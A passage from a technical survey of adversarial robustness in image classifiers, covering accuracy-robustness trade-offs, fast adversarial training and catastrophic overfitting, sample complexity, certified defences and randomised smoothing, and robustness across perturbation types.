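An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$, here 0.2, can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features of an attacked positive input then follow the same distribution as those of a clean negative input. A change of 0.2 is too small to reverse the strong feature, which would take a change of more than 1.

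Now consider inputs with a strong feature of +1 and weak features that follow the negative distribution. Clean inputs of this kind belong to the negative class and make up 5% of it. Attacked inputs of this kind belong to the positive class and make up 95% of it. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so whenever it gets the attacked input right, it gets the matching clean input wrong. Accepting one point of clean error here can therefore gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy. The exchange is no better for any other combination of features, so

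$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. One that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives up an accurate but fragile source of information, as in the example with two features.

The theorem shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can come from the data itself, but it doesn't show that this happens with photographs. In the artificial data, the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, so no classifier can be perfect under attack. For photographs, human vision and the distances between CIFAR-10 classes suggest that a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

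### How much of the loss comes from limited data and methods

Between 2017 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 networks gained about 30 points of robust accuracy and six points of clean accuracy. The trade-off alone therefore can't explain the early networks' loss of clean accuracy, because it would require more robust networks to be less accurate. The early networks were well short of the limits set by the data, and much of the clean accuracy they lost was recoverable.

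Like Yang and colleagues' earlier tests, newer results on training images suggest that data are the main limit. Amini and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for two leading CIFAR-10 networks, before adding MeanSparse, using AutoAttack's self-adjusting form of PGD with the cross-entropy loss:

| Network | Clean, training images | Under attack, training images | Clean, test images | Under attack, test images |
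|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 73.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 99.4% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 73.5% |

These networks are both accurate and robust on their training images, so neither their size nor the attack budget prevents this combination. On new images, robust accuracy is about 20 points lower, while clean accuracy is only six points lower. The networks may have memorised some of the training images, a problem that more data should reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues' results fit this reading. One of their networks, trained entirely on synthetic images, reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy, slightly better than the previous record holder on robustness.

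The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on the method. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a standard one, loses the least in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking. Its clean accuracy is 95.2%, which is 4.3 points below that of the best standard network but higher than that of any network in the table of records above.

These results don't prove that enough data would eliminate the remaining loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the best robust networks are well behind the best standard ones, but nobody in these studies has trained them on synthetic data at a comparable scale. Some of the loss on these datasets may be unavoidable, such as when two classes differ only in fine texture that an attacker can erase.

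### Do robust networks classify as people do?

Like people, robust networks resist small perturbations. Reznik and colleagues tested whether the networks' boundaries between classes also resemble people's. They used the four ImageNet networks described above, all adversarially trained at 4/255.

They built images on which two of the networks disagreed. The image generator BigGAN produced the pictures, and a search procedure adjusted the generator's inputs until one network confidently classified the picture as, say, a lion and the other as a golden retriever. The search needed no gradients, so hidden gradients could not affect it. With six pairs of networks, eight classes and three images for each combination, this gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for 168 images, so ten people judged each image.

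Each network was tested on images built to make it disagree with another network. The networks predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when people said they were certain, the networks matched them on only 48.0% to 52.6% of trials.

The average was bound to be about 50%, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and every human choice therefore agreed with exactly one of them. But a network that classified as people do would have scored about 86%, and its rivals correspondingly less. No network scored higher than the others, which means that each had its own errors for the search to exploit.

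Results on images built to make other networks disagree are better evidence of a general difference. On those images, the four networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images, and these matched people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. On average, a network agreed with a person on 67.3% of images, while two people agreed on 81.3%.

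Among the 17, the more robust ones did not agree more closely with people, though a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship. Hoak and colleagues had also found that average similarity to human behaviour poorly predicts a network's robustness.

The study did not include standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training makes a network classify images more as people do. Earlier work with MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests that it does. When researchers designed images that a robust network and a standard one would classify differently, people usually agreed with the robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images, which fooled people and the network in the same way, also suggest that the two rely on some of the same features.

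The networks could disagree about the generated pictures even if each had learned what it was trained to do. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of real images, and the generated pictures were not limited to that distance. Farther out, the training objective does not determine where the boundary lies, so it can differ between networks.

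## What does it cost to make the attack examples, and can they be avoided?

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per update takes roughly eight to eleven times as much computation as standard training. Single-step versions reduce this to about two times, but the model being trained can suddenly lose all its robustness. Adversarial training also needs more data than standard training. Some methods avoid attack examples altogether, but the resulting models have usually been less robust.

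### Counting the passes

A standard training update consists of a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate that training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as standard training, or eleven times as much for ten steps.

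Bartoldson and colleagues count in more detail and calculate that TRADES training takes nine times as much computation as standard training. A backward pass normally takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so a standard update takes the equivalent of three forward passes. An attack step doesn't need the gradient for the parameters, which halves the computation in its backward pass, so the whole step takes two. Ten steps take 20, and one more forward pass gives the clean output that the TRADES attack needs for comparison. Computing the TRADES loss and its gradient on clean and attacked images takes another six, for a total of 27. By the same count, ordinary PGD training takes 23, just under eight times as much as standard training.

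In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 5,418 minutes, about 6.9 times as long as the 780 minutes for standard training.

Large training sets multiply this computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network on 500 million examples, while a standard run of 200 passes over CIFAR-10 shows a network 10 million. With 50 times as many images and nine times the computation per image, their run took about 450 times the computation of a standard run with the same network.

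### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues removed most of the extra computation by using each backward pass twice. The pass used to update the parameters can also give the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. Their method, free adversarial training, uses the image gradient to take an FGSM step, which changes the perturbation for the next update.

A single step would be a weak attack, so the method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row while the perturbation builds up. It makes $1/m$ as many passes through the data, so the total number of updates stays the same. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one.

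With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. The network classified 86.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 46.3% under PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for seven-step PGD training. With two repeats, it classified 91.5% of clean images correctly but only 33.4% under attack. On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four graphics processors, whereas two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 processors for adversarial training.

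### Training on a single step

FGSM had failed as a training attack in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to it in *Fast is better than free*. They started from a random point within the budget, took one step of 10/255 and clipped the total perturbation to 8/255. Each update needs two forward and two backward passes, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes as much computation as two epochs of standard training.

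They also borrowed techniques from competitions in fast standard training, including lower numerical precision and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The CIFAR-10 results below all use these techniques.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
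| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free training, eight repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training is almost five points more robust than single-step training, although they call the two equally effective. Much of the speed also comes from the borrowed techniques, since they cut free training from 785 minutes to 21, though the two times were measured on different networks.

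### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks becomes moderately robust, then loses all its resistance to PGD within about one epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports this collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero. Its accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone who monitored only FGSM would have seen an improvement.

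FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient is the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The similarity fell sharply during the collapse, so the FGSM step no longer led to high loss. They produced the same failure in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, so depth is not the cause.

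In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network, trained on steps of 8/255, had high accuracy against a step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply against a step of 2/255. It had learned to withstand perturbations close to those used in training, but not all smaller ones in the same direction.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation in training to change each pixel value by exactly plus or minus ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety was not essential.

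Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average perturbation shorter, so the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate. For a step of size α from a random start in $d$ dimensions, the root mean square length is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

For α = 10/255 and ε = 8/255, this equals a change of about 7/255 in every pixel value. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start should then work equally well, and it did. When training was stopped before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.4% with the 7/255 step, 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step.

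A random start reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the same study, it raised the largest workable training budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

### Remedies for the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point diverge. It prevented the collapse even at large budgets, but it is slow because training has to differentiate the gradients themselves. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another remedy, which penalises "abnormal" examples, whose loss falls under attack. A few of these appear before the collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast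 Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that running PGD training for a few batches after a collapse lets the network recover.

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' method, adjusts the step length instead. Suppose that the loss initially rises at a certain rate along the attack direction, and that after a step of α₀ it rises at only a share $v$ of that rate. If the loss is roughly quadratic, it peaks at a distance of

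$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}.$$

For example, if the rate falls to 80% of its initial value after a step of 2/255, the peak is at 10/255. SORA picks random step sizes between zero and a running estimate of α*, up to a fixed maximum. This needs almost no extra computation, since training already computes both gradients. In one run, a related measure of gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

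Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 methods with the same network, schedule and data. These are some of the averages over three runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
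| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |

NuAT and LIET are both single-step methods. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, while LIET reduces the attack's use of label information. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy under PGD, so a collapse late in training did not reduce a method's score to zero.

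Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this holds only against PGD without weight averaging. Weight averaging uses a running average of the parameters from successive updates. Pan and Yao say that they gave every method this averaging, so the fairer comparison is PGD with averaging, which has the highest robust accuracy in the table. NuAT comes within half a point of it and takes about 40% as long. Averages across runs can also hide unstable training. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs.

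A newer remedy also uses averaged parameters. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved both the current and the averaged parameters every 100 batches during a collapse. Over one 100-batch interval, the current network's accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46%. Moving gradually from the averaged parameters to the current ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but, after the collapse, removed about 70% of the robustness. Pan infers that the training loss provides almost no signal for correcting this drift in the parameters.

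This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where accuracy under the training attack doubled, so the training loss should have fallen. Pan's setup uses heavy label smoothing, which may hide part of the change because it keeps the loss fairly high even for confident correct answers.

His remedy resets the network to its averaged parameters whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than a threshold. He applied it to a new single-step method that, without resets, collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With resets, it never collapsed and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as PGD training with weight averaging. The remedy doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged parameters drift too.

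### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, inputs from the two classes $y = \pm 1$ follow normal distributions with means $y\theta$ and standard deviation σ in each of $d$ dimensions. The vector θ has length about $\sqrt{d}$, and σ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. One example is then enough for good clean accuracy. For robustness to ℓ∞ changes of size ε, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples of at least the order of

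$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}.$$

A simple learner shows where the $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. It multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector $w$, and classifies by the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its accuracy under attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \theta - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|}{\sigma \|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Φ is the same normal probability function as before. With $n$ examples, each weight contains noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. In $w \cdot \theta$ this noise mostly cancels out. In the sum of absolute weights it can't cancel, and the attacker exploits all of it. The noise becomes harmless only when $n$ is well above $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

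Suppose that $d$ is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 10 and ε is 0.5. The learner's approximate accuracy is then:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The theorem leaves out constants, and photographs do not follow the model it assumes, so robust training does not necessarily need 55 times as many photographs.

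### Robust overfitting and extra images

Lack of data also affects long training runs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, even as robustness on the training images keeps improving. This decline, which they called robust overfitting, also occurs in multi-step training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that it is gradual, whereas catastrophic overfitting is sudden. Rice and colleagues showed that plain PGD training, stopped at the right time, gave about as much robustness as most of the more elaborate methods that came after it.

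Extra images can improve robustness even without labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar images from a larger collection, and then trained a robust network on both sets. The robust network was 59.5% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with about 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but it also had a different architecture and used a TRADES-style loss.

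They proved that unlabelled data can close the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' model. In the example above, a learner with one labelled input can label new inputs with 84% accuracy. Averaging many inputs with these labels gives a vector close to the direction of θ, because the wrong labels shorten the average but barely change its direction.

Image generators provided much larger training sets. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used up to 50 million synthetic images to set the early 2023 record of 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao exclude synthetic data from their benchmark. They warn that very large synthetic sets may blur the distinction between training and test images and make networks look more robust than they are.

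### Sample size for transformers

Robust overfitting may not be unavoidable when a network fits its training data perfectly. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer. Each artificial image has a few patches. One contains a signal μ that identifies the class, and the others contain only noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio is

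$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma_p \sqrt{d}}.$$

The number of training images $N$ that the theorem requires depends on the attacker's ℓ2 budget τ for each patch. For small budgets, $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ only has to exceed a constant. For budgets closer to the length of μ, $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ has to exceed a constant divided by the target training loss, so a target of 0.01 requires on the order of 100 times as many images. At these larger budgets, the attack also stops the attention layer from learning, and the transformer behaves like a linear model.

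If $N$ is large enough, the robust training loss falls to its target, and the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \Big(1 - \frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)^2\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Setting τ to zero gives the bound on clean error. If the clean bound is one in a million and τ is half the signal's length, the exponent shrinks to a quarter and the robust bound rises to about 3%.

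These are sufficient conditions, so they do not prove that training with fewer images would fail. The theorem also assumes that $d$ is much larger than $N^2$. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, each patch would need billions of values, but a whole image has only 3,072.

### Paying once, in pretraining

All the methods above repeat adversarial training for every new task. In the October preprint *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether a model could learn to be robust once and then carry that robustness over to new tasks. The model learns each task in context: it receives labelled examples, called demonstrations, along with the input to classify, and its parameters don't change. The attack alters only the input to classify, so the demonstrations are clean.

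The tasks resemble Ilyas and colleagues' example of two normally distributed classes, with means μ and −μ and a common covariance matrix Σ, but each task rotates the data differently. Before this rotation, the best classifier under an ℓ2 attack has weights

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and τ, here a number rather than a budget, is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's budget. With the numbers from Ilyas and colleagues' example, the best weights on clean data are 1 and 10. At an ℓ2 budget of about 0.51, τ equals 1 and the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, so the classifier hardly uses the fragile feature.

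Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention can learn this rule through adversarial pretraining. After $T$ pretraining tasks with $N$ demonstrations each, its robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the order of $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$. A model with standard pretraining generally can't reach the lowest robust error, even with unlimited data. Adversarial pretraining still reduces clean accuracy, and robust prediction still needs more data. It needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ demonstrations to come as close to the best possible error as standard prediction does with one.

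He also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on choosing between two classes of photographs, using classes that were absent from pretraining:

| Pretraining | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Some robustness therefore carried over to new classes, but 52.8% under attack is modest, since guessing would score 50% on clean images. The theorems also assume that all tasks share the same μ and Σ apart from the rotation, and nobody has tested the approach at the scale of current pretrained models.

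### Penalties instead of attacks

Training can also penalise the properties that make attacks easy. For an ℓ∞ budget, a gradient penalty adds the approximate rise in loss that an FGSM step would cause:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, the penalty uses the gradient's ordinary length. In both cases it measures the slope only at the image itself, so the penalty can be low even when the loss rises steeply a short distance away. The curvature penalties described earlier address this by comparing gradients at two points, but they gave somewhat less robustness than adversarial training.

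Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that one curvature penalty uses the FGSM point as its second point, so it still computes an attack direction. Another method searches for the point where the loss departs most from a straight line, which takes about as much computation as PGD training. They conclude that replacing adversarial training with such penalties had not produced more robust networks.

### Training on interval bounds

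Interval bound propagation replaces the search for a bad perturbation with a calculation that covers all of them. It starts with a range for each pixel value, from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$, and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs before the activation function have

$$\text{midpoints } Wc + b, \qquad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

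where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then sets any negative endpoints to zero. Training minimises the loss for the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible scores of the others. If the correct class still wins, no permitted perturbation can fool the network, whatever the attack.

The ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how units depend on one another. Suppose two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit adds them and another copies the first. Their ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.6, so the calculated range for their difference is 0.2 to 0.8. But the difference equals the second input, so its true range is only 0.4 to 0.6. These errors can grow from layer to layer. To keep the ranges narrow, training has to restrict the network, which makes it less accurate.

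Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that these defences had been shown to work mostly on small networks, low-resolution images and attacks limited to small changes. A year later, Wong and colleagues wrote that certified defences had reached networks of reasonable size, but still guaranteed less robustness than had been measured for adversarial training.

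### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any design. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The underlying network usually trains on noisy images, which can be made without running an attack.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label. If $p$ is above one half, the answer stays the same for every ℓ2 change shorter than

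$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The argument resembles the one for concentration of measure. The noisy copies that receive the winning label fill some region of input space. Moving the image by a distance $r$ reduces the region's probability most if the region's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. Even then, the probability is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. When $r$ is less than $R$, this bound is greater than one half.

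For example, if σ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.99, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. That is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. But it doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget, which allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74. It fully covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 5.3/255.

In practice, $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on $p$ is only 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Smoothing therefore moves much of the computation from training to use, since classifying one image takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes, compared with one for an adversarially trained network.

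On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 12% within an ℓ2 radius of 3, which Shafahi and colleagues equate to an ℓ∞ budget of about 2/255. At that budget, Wong and colleagues' single-step network kept 43% accuracy under PGD. This comparison is biased towards adversarial training, because a stronger attack than PGD could lower the 43%, whereas the 12% holds against any attack within the radius. The guarantee also covers changes that alter a few pixels by far more than 2/255.

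All of these replacements still require choosing a norm and a size in advance. The gradient penalty has a different formula for each norm, and interval training uses a box of half-width ε. Smoothing has no explicit budget during training, but its normally distributed noise gives an ℓ2 guarantee, and σ sets the scale of that guarantee. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the guaranteed radius for a given $p$, but the heavier noise hides more of the image, so $p$ usually falls and the classifier makes more mistakes on clean images.

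## Does training on one attack protect against others?

Adversarial training protects well against attacks that search more effectively for perturbations of the kind and size used in training. It protects less well against larger perturbations, and may give almost no protection against a different kind of change, such as a small rotation or a few heavily altered pixels. A network trained on several kinds of change at once resists all of them to some extent, but usually resists each one less well than a network trained on that kind alone.

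### A stronger search within the same budget

How well a network resists a stronger search for adversarial examples depends on the strength of the attack it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples lost only about three percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while their network trained on FGSM examples had zero accuracy under PGD.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, ran into this problem with the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The ℓ1 version of PGD is slow because each step changes only the value with the largest gradient. They wrote a faster attack that changes a chosen share of the values at each step, those with the largest gradients. When they kept that share fixed during training, the network overfitted to it and gained no general robustness.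 Choosing the share at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20%, solved the problem.

Attackers can also use more computing power to search for inputs that fool a text classifier. Howe and colleagues studied language models on classification tasks in *Scaling trends in language model robustness* (2025). According to a summary in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), extra computing power currently helps the attacker more than the defender when model size is fixed. Larger models were not consistently more robust, but they made better use of computing power devoted to defence, so the advantage might eventually pass to the defender.

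### A larger budget

Training at one budget does not guarantee robustness at a larger one, and accuracy can fall sharply. In the earlier example with two features, the best classifier for a budget of 0.02 gets over 99.9% of inputs right under attack at that budget. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker can reverse the feature the classifier mainly relies on, and its accuracy falls to about four inputs in a million.

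Deep networks also lose much of their robustness when the perturbations are larger than those they were trained on. Awad and colleagues' target networks, trained at 2/255, were at most 13% accurate under PGD at 5/255.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured the effect more systematically on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked each network at six ℓ∞ budgets, from 1 to 32 steps out of 255, and compared its accuracy with the best that adversarial training had achieved at each budget:

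$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from adversarial training at } \varepsilon_k}.$$

A standard network scored 7.3. Training at 1 step raised the score to 46.4, at 4 steps to 72.1 and at 16 steps to 89.1. The network trained at 1 step, the smallest budget, therefore kept less than half of the accuracy attainable across the whole range. But clean accuracy fell from 86.2% with training at 1 step to 74.5% at 16.

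### A different kind of change

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on one kind of change and tested them on others. The budgets for MNIST were 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. The budgets for CIFAR-10 were 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. The spatial attack could shift an image by up to 3 pixels in each direction and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. Each figure below is the accuracy on 1,000 test images, where an image counts as robust only if every attack of that kind failed.

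| Data set and training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | under 1% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | not reported |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | not reported | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | not reported | 16.4% | about 9% |
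| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | not reported | 66.2% | not reported |

On MNIST, training on ℓ∞ attacks gave no protection against ℓ1 attacks and hardly any against ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, it gave a little protection against ℓ1 attacks and almost none against rotations and shifts. Robustness transferred well between ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ1 attacks also resisted most ℓ∞ attacks.

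The sizes of the budgets explain part of this pattern. An ℓ1 budget of 10 lets the attacker turn ten black pixels white, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 does not allow any pixel to change that much. But the ℓ∞ budget does allow all 784 pixels of a digit to change by 0.3, which gives an ℓ1 length of 235, more than 23 times the ℓ1 budget. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is only about six, which may be why ℓ1 training helped more against ℓ∞ attacks there.

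PGD in the ℓ2 norm also made the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network look much safer than it was. Under this attack, the network classified 78.1% of digits correctly, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. The Boundary Attack, which uses a network's predictions but no gradients, reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%. The same attack was weaker than PGD against the ℓ2-trained network.

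Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues had found. An ℓ2 attacker can brighten a few black pixels well past a filter's threshold, but the filter's gradient is zero below the threshold, which gives PGD no information about which pixels to change. The thresholds therefore mask the gradients for attacks in norms the network was not trained on, even though PGD works properly against it in ℓ∞.

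### When one robustness excludes another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some data, a classifier must give up one kind of robustness to gain another. They used the artificial data on which Tsipras and colleagues had shown that accuracy and robustness conflict. In the earlier numerical example, one strong feature matches the class 95% of the time, and 1,000 weak features are each slightly correlated with it.

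An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can make all the weak features look like those of the other class, but can't reverse the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but that budget is far too small to shift 1,000 weak ones.

Now take a positive input after the ℓ∞ attack and a negative input after the ℓ1 attack. Both have a strong feature that looks positive and weak features that look negative, and they follow exactly the same distribution. If a classifier calls a share $q$ of such inputs positive, it is right on a share $q$ of the first group and $1-q$ of the second. The same argument applies with the classes exchanged, so for every classifier

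$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty \text{ attack} + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \text{ attack} \le 1.$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and at most 5% under the ℓ1 attack. One that averages the weak features has about 99.9% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack and 0.1% under the ℓ∞ attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy under each, and no classifier has a better average across the two attacks.

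A second theorem covers rotations and shifts. The features are pixels on a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak ones. Shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, for example, give 49 positions. A classifier that ignores those positions is safe from the spatial attack but has only weak features left, which the ℓ∞ attack reverses. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least one half, minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

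The trade-off is less strict for real photographs. The ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network had 66.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks, which add up to well over 100%. Tramèr and Boneh say their data are much simpler than real data, and they suggest only that networks learn superficial patterns with some of the same properties.

### Training on several attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of change the defender can think of. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. One makes an adversarial example of each kind and trains on the one with the highest loss, while the other trains on all of them. These are the results of the first method, where "any" means that the attacker may choose the kind of change separately for each image:

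| Data set and attacks | Best single-attack networks | Joint network, each attack | Joint network, any |
|---|---|---|---|
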